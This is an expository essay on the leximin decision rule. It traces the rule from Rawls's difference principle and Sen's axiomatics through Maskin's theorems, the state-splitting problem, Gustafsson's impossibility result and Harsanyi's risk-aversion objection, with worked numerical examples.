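# Leximin: breaking maximin's ties between acts with equally bad worst outcomes

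## How leximin breaks maximin's ties, and where the rule came from

Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows what each option could lead to but has no idea how likely the possibilities are. Maximin, the simpler rule, ranks options only by their worst possible result, so two options tie when their worst results are equally bad. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst results, then the third-worst if those also tie, and so on, much as a dictionary orders two words with the same first letter by their second. Philosophers and economists worked the rule out in the 1970s to judge how a society treats its worst-off members, but it can also guide one person's choice under uncertainty.

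### Maximin and its ties

Decision theorists lay out such a choice as a table. Each row is an act the chooser could take, and each column is a state, a way the world might be. The chooser's act does not affect which state obtains. Each cell gives the outcome of an act in a state. In a decision under ignorance, the chooser knows the outcome in every cell but cannot assign a probability to any state. This is a deeper ignorance than thinking the states equally likely, which would give each one a probability.

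Here are four acts and three states, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The last column lists each act's outcomes again in rising order.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | From worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1, 4, 6 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 6 | 1, 6, 9 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1, 5, 8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1, 1, 50 |

Someone who follows maximin finds the lowest number in each row and takes the act whose lowest number is highest. The lowest number in every row here is 1, so maximin ranks all four acts as equally good.

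That is hard to accept for A and B. Their outcomes match in states 1 and 3, but in state 2 B yields 9 and A yields 4. The chooser will never regret taking B instead of A, but may well regret taking A instead of B. Under the principle of strong dominance, the chooser should prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some state. Maximin violates this principle because it is indifferent between A and B when the chooser should prefer B.

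The violation is mild. Maximin never ranks a dominated act above the act that dominates it, because improving some cells of a row and worsening none cannot lower the row's minimum. It also ranks two acts correctly when one is better in every state. It goes wrong only when the improvement leaves the minimum unchanged, because it then ties the two acts.

One could patch maximin by removing dominated acts before applying the rule. In the table this removes only A. Each of B, C and D does better than each of the other two in some state and worse in another, so the patched rule still leaves a three-way tie.

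### The leximin rule

Let a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ be the outcomes of act a sorted from worst to best, with repeats kept, and let b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ be the sorted outcomes of act b. Leximin ranks a above b exactly when aᵣ > bᵣ at some place r and aᵢ = bᵢ at every earlier place i. If the two lists are identical, the acts rank equally.

In the example, every list begins with 1, so leximin compares the second entries. These are 6 for B, 5 for C, 4 for A and 1 for D, so the ranking is B, C, A, D.

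Leximin sorts each act's outcomes from worst to best, so it doesn't matter which state an outcome came from. For example, C is better than A in state 1 but worse in the other two states. Leximin still ranks C higher because C's second-worst outcome (5, in state 3) is better than A's (4, in state 2).

Leximin always respects strong dominance. Suppose a is at least as good as b in every state and better in at least one. Raising some numbers in a list and lowering none cannot reduce its smallest entry, its second-smallest, or any later one, so no entry in a's sorted list is lower than the corresponding entry in b's. The two lists must differ somewhere, because a's numbers have the larger sum. At the first place where they differ, a has the higher number, so leximin prefers a.

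D comes last because the rule strikes out tied outcomes one copy at a time. D yields 1 in two states, so after one copy is struck out against the single 1 in each rival list, D still has a 1, which is lower than the rivals' 4, 5 and 6. Striking out every 1 would leave 50 as D's worst outcome and put D first. The study notes in jzhao.xyz's *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* warn that striking out every copy of a value, unlike striking out a single copy, can violate dominance.

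D would still come last if its best outcome were 5,000 instead of 50, because the comparison ends at the second-worst outcome. Leximin uses only the order of outcomes, not the distances between them, so a chooser needs to know only which of two outcomes is better, not by how much.

### From Rawls to Sen

Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, credit the mathematician John Milnor with giving the first axiomatic account, in 1954, of maximin as a rule for choice under complete ignorance. Leximin, the tie-breaking version, took shape in a separate debate about the fair distribution of social benefits.

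The central figure in that debate was the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) looks for principles to govern the basic institutions of a society. He imagines people choosing these principles together in what he calls the original position. Behind a "veil of ignorance", they don't know what place they will occupy in the society and have no basis for estimating the probabilities. Rawls argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. For the remaining goods, chiefly income, wealth and authority, they would adopt the difference principle, under which inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If entrepreneurs have better prospects than unskilled labourers, for instance, the gap is justified only if narrowing it would make the labourers worse off.

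The difference principle in this form shares maximin's weakness. If the table above describes four societies with three members each, A gives its members 1, 4 and 6. Moving from A to B helps the second member and harms nobody, but the principle does not favour the move because the least advantaged member gains nothing. Rawls recognised this problem. He had assumed that expectations are "close-knit", meaning that nobody's prospects can change without changing everybody else's. For cases where that assumption fails, he states a lexical difference principle, which first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, where that is equal, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* (Shenoy and Martin, 1983) locates the passage on pages 81 to 83 of the 1971 edition.

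Rawls stated the lexical principle but set it aside because he thought it unlikely to matter in practice. He argued that when a change would greatly benefit the more advantaged, there will surely be some way to pass part of the gain to those below. He therefore kept the simpler form throughout the book. In 1974 he reaffirmed maximin as his criterion, though "perhaps not without hesitation", as Mongin and Pivato put it.

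Rawls's note to the lexical principle cites the economist Amartya Sen, who had stated the same idea in a footnote on page 138 of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone 2011) describes how the two men taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard in 1968 with the economist Kenneth Arrow, when both books were still manuscripts and Rawls read all of Sen's. Sen extended maximin to fix the fault that A and B illustrate. He applied it repeatedly, moving up from the worst-off person, so that the rule would satisfy the strong Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

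In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen (1974) showed that when a fixed income is shared among several people, maximin can be indifferent to a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one with the same needs. Suppose three such people have incomes of 1, 4 and 10. If the richest gives 2 to the middle one, the incomes become 1, 6 and 8. Maximin is indifferent because the lowest income is still 1, while the "lexicographic maximin rule", as Sen then called it, favours the transfer.

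Maximin and leximin both fail a second requirement. Sen proposed that a small loss to the worst-off person should sometimes be acceptable if it comes with a large transfer from the richest person to someone in between. Moving from incomes of 5, 6 and 100 to incomes of 4.9, 50 and 56.1 would be an example. Leximin rejects every such exchange because it compares the lowest incomes first and rejects the option with the lower one, in this case 4.9 rather than 5. The incomes of people above the bottom affect leximin's ranking only when the people at the bottom are equally badly off.

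### Sen's derivation for two people

The rule received its present name two years later, in Sen's *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), where he calls it leximin "for brevity, and not out of disrespect". He notes that plain maximin can violate even the Pareto principle, which leximin satisfies. The paper mainly derives leximin from simpler requirements, starting with a two-person society, where Sen thought the rule's rationale was clearest.

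He takes as given a single ranking of positions, where a position is the situation of being a certain person in a certain social arrangement. Four requirements then govern how to pass from that ranking to a ranking of arrangements:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The method must work for every logically possible ranking of positions.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How two arrangements compare depends only on the positions within those two.
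- **The grading principle of justice.** Suppose one can pair each person in arrangement x with a person in arrangement y, so that nobody in x is worse off than their partner in y. Then x is at least as good as y, and it is better if someone in x is better off than their partner.
- **Two-person ordinal equity.** Suppose one person is better off under x and the other under y, and the first is worse off than the second under both. Then x is at least as good as y.

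Equity is the distinctively Rawlsian requirement. When two people's interests conflict and one of them is worse off than the other either way, the worse-off person's preference prevails. Utilitarians can accept the grading principle but not equity, because they rank arrangements by total welfare, which depends on how much each person gains or loses.

Sen proved that when there are two people and at least three possible arrangements, leximin is the only method that meets all four requirements. The grading principle alone settles most comparisons, including every case where the worse-off positions are equal. It does not settle cases where x has the higher minimum and y has the higher maximum. For example, suppose x gives the two people 3 and 5, while y gives them 1 and 9. Applied directly, equity implies only that x is at least as good as y, whereas leximin ranks x strictly higher.

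To close the gap, Sen brings in a third arrangement, z, in which both people fall between the two bottom positions, say at 2 and 2.5. The first person is better off under z than under y (2 against 1), the second is worse off (2.5 against 9), and the first is the worse off of the two either way. Equity therefore makes z at least as good as y. The grading principle makes x better than z, since 3 beats 2 and 5 beats 2.5, so x is better than y. By independence, this ranking holds even when z is not available. The argument would still work if the 9 were replaced with nine million.

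Sen wanted axioms that would show separately what a person accepts in accepting leximin, and he did not offer them as a justification of the rule. He had reservations about the equity axiom in particular because it leaves out the sizes of gains and losses. He thought this objection weakens as we know those sizes less precisely. If nobody can say whether one person's gain exceeds another's loss, giving priority to the worse-off of the two looks reasonable.

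### Larger societies, and what Rawls intended

He had a stronger doubt about the step from two people to many. Equity combines easily with a second, seemingly harmless condition, that people who are equally well off under both arrangements should not influence the comparison. Suppose arrangement x gives three people 3, 4 and 8, z gives them 2, 5 and 8, and y gives them 1, 5 and 9. Between x and z, the third person is unaffected, and the first person, who is worse off than the second in both, does better under x. So x is at least as good as z. Between z and y, the second person is unaffected, and the same reasoning about the first and third people shows that z is at least as good as y. Therefore x is at least as good as y, although two of the three people do better under y.

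Each step weighed only two people's interests against each other, and the chain can be any length. Sen used this kind of argument to show that the worst-off person's interest prevails over the opposed interests of everyone else, however large the society. He asked whether that makes sense when the others number a billion. Anyone who finds the rule attractive for two people but absurd for a billion has to reject one of the argument's assumptions, and the condition about unaffected people is the obvious candidate.

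How far this objection applies to Rawls depends on what he meant by the least advantaged. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, observe that most writers treat the difference principle as leximin, and argue that this is a misreading. Rawls wrote that the parties did not agree "to think of the least advantaged as literally the worst off individual". He meant a group, perhaps everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone below the average unskilled worker. Benefits to this group take absolute priority over benefits to anyone outside it, but within the group one member's gain can compensate for another's loss.

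On this reading Rawls can reject some of leximin's verdicts. Tungodden and Vallentyne consider a version in which the group includes everyone less than 5 units above the worst-off person. It compares total benefits, counting each person's benefits only up to the line 5 units above the worst-off person. In a distribution of 1, 5 and 10, the line is at 6 and the total is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. In a distribution of 2, 2 and 10, the line is at 7 and the total is 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. The first is therefore more just under this version, whereas leximin favours the second because its lowest figure is higher.

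However, there is less room for disagreement than the talk of groups suggests. The usual definitions of the disadvantaged draw the line at some percentage of average or median benefits, so they never include the best-off when there is any inequality. Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that if the worst-off people fall below such a line, the difference principle can never favour an arrangement that lowers the minimum, unless its rankings are circular. Rawls did not intend leximin, but someone who follows his suggestions for defining the group may end up close to it.

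### From people to states

The same arithmetic gives a rule for individual choice if the columns of the table stand for states instead of people. An arrangement of society becomes an act, and a person's welfare becomes the outcome of the act in a state. The Pareto principle becomes strong dominance. The original position makes this translation natural, because someone who must choose a society without knowing who they will be faces a table of this kind, with "I turn out to be the first person" as state 1. Rawls remarks that his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy would assign their place.

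Rawls nonetheless keeps the two uses separate. In the book he reserves "maximin" for choice under uncertainty, partly so that readers will not think the difference principle rests on an extreme aversion to risk. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the standard of fairness and the rule of choice "two very different things" and tries to defend the first without relying on the second. An argument for leximin as a principle of justice therefore does not by itself justify using it to choose between acts.

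Part of the case for leximin carries over from justice to individual choice, and one part becomes easier. As a rule of justice, leximin requires comparing the welfare of different people, which many economists of Sen's generation distrusted. A single chooser only has to rank their own possible outcomes. Tie-breaking also matters more in individual choice. Rawls could set the lexical principle aside because he believed that gains at the top of a society can nearly always be made to reach the bottom. Nothing comparable links the states in a decision, so a lottery can double its prize without changing what the losers receive.

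Equity is harder to translate from people to states. It expresses the idea that the worse-off person has the stronger claim. For states, it requires that if state 1 is worse than state 2 whichever act one takes, the act that does better in state 1 is at least as good. But states have no claims, and the chooser who loses in state 2 is the same person who would have gained in state 1. Equity between states is therefore a form of pessimism rather than a principle of fairness, and it needs a separate defence. Maskin's 1979 paper *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* supplied axioms for that purpose, stated directly for acts and states.

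## What the repair costs: the ranking depends on how states are counted

Maskin derives leximin for individual choice without any equity axiom. He treats states as people and acts as social arrangements, applies a theorem about societies that the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers presented in 1975, and translates the result back. This approach assumes that there is a definite number of states, which is questionable, though the same assumption about people is harmless.

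### The conditions behind leximin and maximin

This table lists the main conditions in Maskin's theorems about the two rules.

| Condition | What it requires | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent ordering | The rule ranks all acts without cycles, and adding an act never changes how two others compare | Yes | Yes |
| State symmetry | It makes no difference which state yields which outcome | Yes | Yes |
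| Ordinality | Only the order of the outcomes matters, not the distances between them | Yes | Yes |
| Weak pessimism | In at least one decision, the rule selects an act whose best outcome is lower than that of a rejected act | Yes | Yes |
| Strong dominance | An act that is at least as good in every state and better in some state ranks higher | No | Yes |
| Independence of non-discriminating states | A state in which all the acts do equally well has no effect on the ranking | No | Yes |
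| Continuity | If an act is among the best in each of a series of tables, it is among the best in the table they approach | Yes | No |
| Splitting invariance | Dividing one state into two with the same outcomes never changes the ranking | Yes | No |

Leximin is the only rule that satisfies the four conditions it shares with maximin as well as strong dominance and independence of non-discriminating states. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies those four conditions as well as continuity, splitting invariance and the mild requirement that an act better in every state ranks higher.

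Acts A and B from the earlier table show why maximin fails the independence condition. Both yield 1 in state 1, so maximin ranks them equally. If that state is removed, maximin ranks B higher, because B's worst remaining outcome is 6 and A's is 4. Applied to people, this condition extended Sen's argument from two persons to a billion. It is easier to accept for states, because a state in which the acts do equally well gives the chooser no reason to choose one over the other.

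The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers leaves two possible rules, leximin and a mirror image that compares the best outcomes first, then the second-best, and so on. Weak pessimism requires only one cautious choice, which is enough to exclude the mirror image. Suppose the chooser once prefers an act yielding 2 and 3 to an act yielding 1 and 4. Under ordinality only the order of the four outcomes matters, so the chooser must keep that preference even if the 4 becomes four million.

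Most of the pessimism therefore comes from assuming that utilities are only ordinal, and a chooser who knows how much better one outcome is than another has a reason to reject that assumption. Maskin also shows what follows when outcomes have measurable utilities and the ranking is continuous and does not depend on the scale's zero point or unit. In that case, a consistent ordering, strong dominance, state symmetry and independence of non-discriminating states single out the Laplace rule, which gives every state the same probability and picks the act with the highest expected utility, here the average across states.

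The theorem about leximin, unlike the one about maximin, requires infinitely many levels of outcome unless the chooser finds all outcomes equally good. With three states and only three levels, 1, 2 and 3, a rule could agree with leximin everywhere except in ranking (1, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2). It would still meet all the conditions, because ordinality only requires the same ranking for other levels in the same order, and there are none.

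### Splitting a state

Suppose act E yields 0 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, while act F yields 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so leximin prefers F because 10 beats 9. If we divide state 2 in two by a detail that affects neither act, such as whether it is raining in Lima, E becomes (0, 9, 9) and F becomes (10, 0, 0). The second-worst outcome is now 9 for E and 0 for F, so leximin prefers E, even though the acts are the same and the chooser has learned nothing.

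*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) gives a more natural example of the problem. Alice must choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without knowing which one Bob will attend. Meeting Bob at the Bach concert is worth 2 to her, meeting him at the Stravinsky concert is worth 1, and missing him is worth 0. Under leximin, she chooses Bach. But if she splits the state in which Bob goes to Stravinsky into two, one for each of the two football teams he might support, she chooses Stravinsky. Nehama considers such a rule ill-defined because the decision depends on information that doesn't affect Alice's payoff.

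The reversal happens because, when two acts share a worst outcome, leximin favours the one that yields it in fewer states. Whoever draws up the table can therefore influence the ranking by choosing how to divide the states. Dividing state 2 puts E first, and dividing state 1 as well puts F first again.

A chooser who could assign probabilities to the states would not have this problem. If state 2 had a probability of one half, splitting it would divide that half between the two new states and leave every act's expected utility unchanged. Under ignorance there is no probability to divide, and nothing else fixes the number of states. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977) therefore looked for a criterion that does not presuppose a fixed list of states, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. Maskin himself thinks that splitting invariance captures complete ignorance better than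 any other condition.

The problem also does not arise for societies. Two equally badly off people are separate people, and it seems right to rank a society with one destitute member above a society with two. Counting states in the same way gives weight to a distinction that may exist only in how the chooser described them.

Maskin shows that leximin still satisfies a weaker form of splitting invariance, which covers only pairs of acts with no outcome in common. The worst outcomes of two such acts must differ, so the comparison ends at the first step, however many copies of each state there are. More generally, leximin agrees with maximin whenever the worst outcomes differ, and maximin also ranks first any act that leximin ranks first. The count therefore affects only the tie-break, though the tie-break is all that leximin adds to maximin.

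### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Philosophers usually object to the Laplace rule for depending on how states are counted. Like leximin, the Laplace rule reverses its ranking of E and F when a state is split. E and F average 4.5 and 5 before the split, and 6 and about 3.3 after it. The economist Ken Binmore regards this as a fatal flaw. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the objection proves too much, because no rule can satisfy splitting invariance, strong dominance, state symmetry, transitivity and expansion consistency together. Transitivity means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Expansion consistency means that adding another act never changes how two acts compare.

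The proof uses three acts and small numbers:

1. With two states, let o1 = (2, 1) and o2 = (1, 2). They differ only in which state yields which outcome, so by state symmetry they rank equally.
2. Split the second state, so that o1 = (2, 1, 1) and o2 = (1, 2, 2). By splitting invariance they still rank equally.
3. Add a third act, o3 = (2, 2, 1). By expansion consistency o1 and o2 still rank equally.
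4. Compare o2 = (1, 2, 2) with o3 = (2, 2, 1) on their own. Swapping the first and third states turns one into the other, so by state symmetry they rank equally. By expansion consistency this remains true when o1 is available.
5. By transitivity, o1 and o3 rank equally. But o3 matches o1 in the first and third states and beats it in the second, so strong dominance requires o3 to rank higher.

Step 2 of the argument fails for leximin and the Laplace rule because both violate splitting invariance. They prefer o2, which yields the worse outcome in one state, to o1, which yields it in two. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule, which scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, rank all three acts equally and so violate strong dominance. Minimax regret, which compares each act with the best available act in each state and minimises the largest shortfall, violates both strong dominance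 and expansion consistency.

The part of the proof that comes before dominance has a longer history. It makes (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) equal, although these acts share only their best and worst outcomes. An act between them, such as (2, 1.5, 1), is at least as good as the first in every state and no better than the second in any. If an act that is at least as good in every state never ranks lower, this act must be equal to both. Arrow and Hurwicz proved the general result that a transitive rule satisfying this weak form of dominance, state symmetry and splitting invariance can depend only on each act's best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* traces the theorem to a discussion paper that Hurwicz wrote in 1951. It also points out the clash with strong dominance, a finding made independently of Gustafsson. Leximin uses the outcomes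 in between to break ties, so it must violate splitting invariance.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for choice under ignorance depends on how one divides the states, because the other four conditions are too plausible to give up. This answers the charge that leximin is uniquely arbitrary, but it defends the Laplace rule equally well. Someone who prefers leximin to the Laplace rule therefore can no longer justify that preference by objecting that the Laplace rule depends on how states are counted.

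Both rules need a principled way to divide the states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct only if some possible act would have different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably make the number of states very large, since one can imagine a bet on almost any detail. Leximin works poorly with so many states. Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008) note in *Characterizing cautious choice* that even defining the rule is technically difficult when there may be infinitely many states.

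In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz thinks that a chooser can always assign at least vague probabilities, partly because there is no good rule for choosing without them. Suppose you and a friend find a discarded plastic bag in a park. Your friend offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case you owe a penny. You should refuse under both maximin and leximin, because losing a penny is worse than losing nothing, and leximin considers other outcomes only when the worst ones are equally bad.

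Schwarz also gives a counterexample to the Laplace rule when states are divided Gustafsson's way. After seeing a thousand black ravens, you can bet a pound for or against the next one being black. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, so the rule favours betting against black. Leximin makes the same bad recommendation with these states, because either bet might win nothing, but the bet against black wins nothing in fewer states.

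These examples are weaker than they look as objections to a rule meant for complete ignorance, since someone who has seen a thousand black ravens is not ignorant. Schwarz would answer that nobody is ever completely ignorant. He concedes that the impossibility theorem does not show that every rule is bad, and that giving up splitting invariance may sometimes be acceptable. He thinks the Laplace rule looks reasonable if the states are divided so that the evidence is neutral between them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Roger White. But he says it is then no longer a rule for ignorance, because it requires the chooser to adopt probabilities and act on them.

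If no list of states is better than another, leximin's tie-breaks are arbitrary. If the evidence favours a list on which the states are equally likely, the chooser has probabilities after all, and needs a reason to use leximin instead of maximising expected utility.

### Other ways to break the ties

The simplest way to keep splitting invariance instead, while still breaking ties, is to count each outcome only once, however many states yield it. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) defines leximin this way. But this rule can prefer a clearly worse act. The distinct outcomes of (0, 0, 10) are 0 and 10, and those of (0, 5, 10) are 0, 5 and 10. Maximin ranks the two acts equally because both have a worst outcome of 0. The set-based rule goes on to compare 10 with 5 and prefers (0, 0, 10), although (0,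 5, 10) is at least as good in every state and better in one.

Ben Larbi and colleagues consider a chooser who knows what each act might yield but cannot list any states. Strong dominance does not apply here, because if one act may yield 10 or 5 and another may yield 8 or 2, there is no way to tell whether the 5 goes with the 8 or with the 2. Set-based leximin still violates a condition that they consider natural. Under this condition, if two acts share a possible outcome, and everything else the first might yield is at least as good as everything else the second might yield, then the first ranks at least as high. Leximin violates it by ranking an act that may yield 0 or 5 above an act that may yield 0, 2, 5 or 10. They prove that if a rule satisfies this condition and a form of expansion consistency, then again only the best and worst outcomes matter.

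Nehama accepts that limit and breaks maximin's ties by the best outcome, in a rule he calls MINthenMAX. The rule is transitive and respects splitting invariance, so Alice goes to the Bach concert whether or not she thinks about football. He proves that no rule can break more of maximin's ties while keeping splitting invariance, state symmetry and the weak form of dominance. Many ties still remain. MINthenMAX ranks (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) equally, since both have a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 10, so it violates strong dominance. It is also extremely cautious about worst outcomes but favors long shots when those outcomes tie. It ranks act D from the earlier table first because of its 50, while leximin ranks D last.

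Some theorists see no need for strong dominance. Mosquera and colleagues distinguish rational choice, which seeks the best act, from cautious choice, which seeks only to avoid disaster, and they do not fault maximin for permitting dominated acts. This distinction explains why a cautious chooser might not seek improvements above the minimum, but not why the chooser should be indifferent to an improvement that carries no risk.

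The remaining option is to give up transitivity. Suppose the chooser ranks acts by their worst outcomes and breaks ties only when one act dominates the other. This rule respects strong dominance and does not depend on how finely the states are divided. But B then ranks above A, while C ranks equally with both. Someone who holds B could swap it for C and then C for A, indifferent each time, and end up with an act that B dominates.

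Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, studied a more discriminating rule of this kind. The protective criterion compares two acts only in the states where their outcomes differ, and prefers the act whose worst outcome in those states is better. It always respects strong dominance, because a dominating act does better in every state where the two differ. It can also rank acts when neither dominates. For example, it prefers (1, 4, 6) to (1, 3, 9), because it ignores the first state and the worst remaining outcomes are 4 and 3. It ranks E and F equally before and after the split, because each yields 0 in at least one state where they differ.

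Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, use three acts to show that the protective criterion's indifference is not transitive. Act a yields 0.8 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, act b yields 0.4 and 0.5, and act c yields 0.5 and 0.4. Acts a and b differ in both states and have the same worst outcome, 0.4, so they rank equally, and so do b and c. But a and c differ only in the first state, where a yields more, so a ranks above c. The criterion's strict preferences are transitive, and leximin agrees with all of them. Leximin only adds rankings between acts that the criterion leaves equal, and it needs the number of states to do so.

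Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, had already accepted intransitive indifference to get a ranking that does not depend on how the states are described. The rules they characterise depend primarily on the best and worst outcomes, and only secondarily on what happens in particular states. Requiring transitive indifference, as Arrow and Hurwicz do, rules out that secondary effect. Cohen and Jaffray (1983), in *Approximations of rational criteria under complete ignorance and the independence axiom*, later found that such rules can come close to transitive indifference. But among rules that also ignore states in which the acts agree, only those that maximin or its optimistic counterpart at least partly approximates can come that close.

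## Does leximin escape the charge of extreme risk aversion?

Maximin also faces the objection that it is absurdly cautious. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying, with a very small chance of dying in a crash.

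| Act | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| Take the New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Take the Chicago job | Death | Excellent job, alive |

Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism against Rawls, argues as follows:

1. Maximin ranks acts by their worst outcomes alone.
2. The worst outcome of the New York job is a poor job, and the worst outcome of the Chicago job is death.
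3. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.
4. If a crash is unlikely enough and the Chicago job is attractive enough, the reasonable choice is to fly.
5. So maximin is not a reasonable rule for choice under uncertainty, and rational people in the original position would not use it.

Leximin gives the same answer as maximin because the worst outcomes differ, so there is no tie to break. Harsanyi describes the lexicographic version in a footnote, and his objection applies to it unchanged.

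Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. These examples depend on the cautious act being safe. In the job example, he assumes that nothing except a plane crash could kill the jobseeker in the near future. If we add a third state, in which a car would kill them if they stayed in New York, both acts have death as their worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin chooses Chicago, because each job leads to death in one state and the Chicago job is better in the others. But if we split the crash into engine failure and pilot error, the Chicago job leads to death in two states, and leximin chooses New York. Whether leximin gives the sensible answer here therefore depends on how we divide the states.

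### The same objection in justice

Harsanyi also describes a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, and the other, who has terminal cancer, would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, the less fortunate of the two, although the drug would do the other patient much more good.

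The tie-break can matter here. If dying untreated is equally bad for both patients, at 0, then treating the healthy patient yields 0 and 50, while treating the cancer patient yields 0 and 1. Maximin is indifferent, and leximin gives the drug to the healthy patient, as Harsanyi thinks the doctor should. His verdict about the difference principle holds only if the cancer patient would be worse off than the healthy patient without treatment. If the cancer patient would be at −0.1 untreated, leximin compares −0.1 and 50 with 0 and 1, and gives the drug to the cancer patient.

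Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a society and not for a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi answered that a country faces the same choice when it divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients. Arrow had already given a large-scale example in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), in which medical procedures keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else is reduced to poverty. Leximin requires such procedures whenever they raise the lowest level of welfare.

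### Two kinds of continuity

Harsanyi thinks the basic problem is a failure of continuity. A misfortune should matter less and less to a choice as its probability falls towards zero, but under maximin and leximin it matters just as much at one in a billion as at one in two.

This objection presupposes probabilities, which a chooser under ignorance does not have. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you are offered a choice between $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. If you take the first bet, you act as if the candidate's chance of winning were at least one half, and if you take the second, as if it were at most one half. Likewise, he says, people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one.

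Pessimistic beliefs cannot always explain leximin's choices without extreme risk aversion. Suppose three acts yield (0, 10), (10, 0) and (4, 4) in states 1 and 2. Maximin and leximin both choose (4, 4). If expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these numbers, no single probability for state 1 explains the choice, because one of the other two acts always has an expected utility of at least 5. The chooser would have to think state 1 nearly certain when considering (0, 10) and state 2 nearly certain when considering (10, 0). It makes more sense to describe the chooser as thinking the states equally likely and being very averse to risk.

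Leximin also has a discontinuity in outcomes, rather than probabilities, that maximin lacks. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1), but it ranks (1 − ε, 100) below (1, 1) for every ε above zero. A loss of a millionth in the worst state therefore outweighs an advantage of 99 in the other. Maximin also ranks (1 − ε, 100) below (1, 1) when ε is above zero, but it ranks the two acts equally when ε is zero, so its ranking does not reverse as leximin's does.

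Leximin violates Maskin's continuity condition because it breaks maximin's ties. In *A characterization of maximin*, Bosmans and Ooghe (2013) derive maximin from continuity, anonymity, a weak Pareto principle and a weak form of equity. Leximin satisfies all of these except continuity.

Leximin also applies maximin's caution to the second-worst outcome and those above it, so it can be the more cautious rule. Maximin is indifferent between (0, 5, 1000) and (0, 5.01, 5.01), so it permits a chooser to take the chance of 1,000. Leximin forbids this because the second act has the better second-worst outcome, 5.01 rather than 5.

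Rawls discusses this difficulty using a choice between (0, n) and (1/n, 1) for larger and larger n. When n is a million, the first act yields either nothing or a million, and the second yields either a millionth or 1. Maximin and leximin choose the second act however large n is. Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational at some point, but answers that such cases cannot arise for the difference principle, because equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy prevent them. That answer relies on facts about societies, so it doesn't help someone who uses leximin to choose between gambles.

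### Leximin as the limit of growing risk aversion

Expected utility theory allows for a good deal of caution. Arrow points out that the utilities in Harsanyi's theory already reflect people's aversion to risk. One way to represent this aversion is to value each outcome u at −exp(−ku), with k positive. Each further unit of u then adds less value than the one before, and a higher k means greater risk aversion.

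For example, let death be 0, the poor job 1 and the excellent job 2. A chooser with k = 5 flies to Chicago if the probability of a crash is below about 1 in 150. With k = 10 the threshold is about 1 in 22,000, and with k = 20 it is about 1 in 485 million. A chooser with any k will fly if the risk is small enough, but a leximin chooser will refuse however small the risk is.

Now give n states equal weight and score each act by the sum of these values. Suppose the sorted lists of acts a and b first differ at place r, where a's outcome is higher by δ. The earlier outcomes match, so they cancel. Act a has at most n outcomes left, each at least bᵣ + δ, so together they lower its score by at most n·exp(−k(bᵣ + δ)). The single outcome bᵣ lowers b's score by exp(−kbᵣ). Act a therefore scores higher whenever n·exp(−kδ) < 1, which is the same as

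k > ln(n)/δ.

Above this value of k, the score ranks the two acts as leximin does. Acts A and D from the first table have outcomes 1, 4, 6 and 1, 1, 50. They first differ in the second place, by 3, so A ranks first for any k above ln(3)/3, or about 0.37. This threshold is sufficient but not necessary, since A overtakes D at about 0.18.

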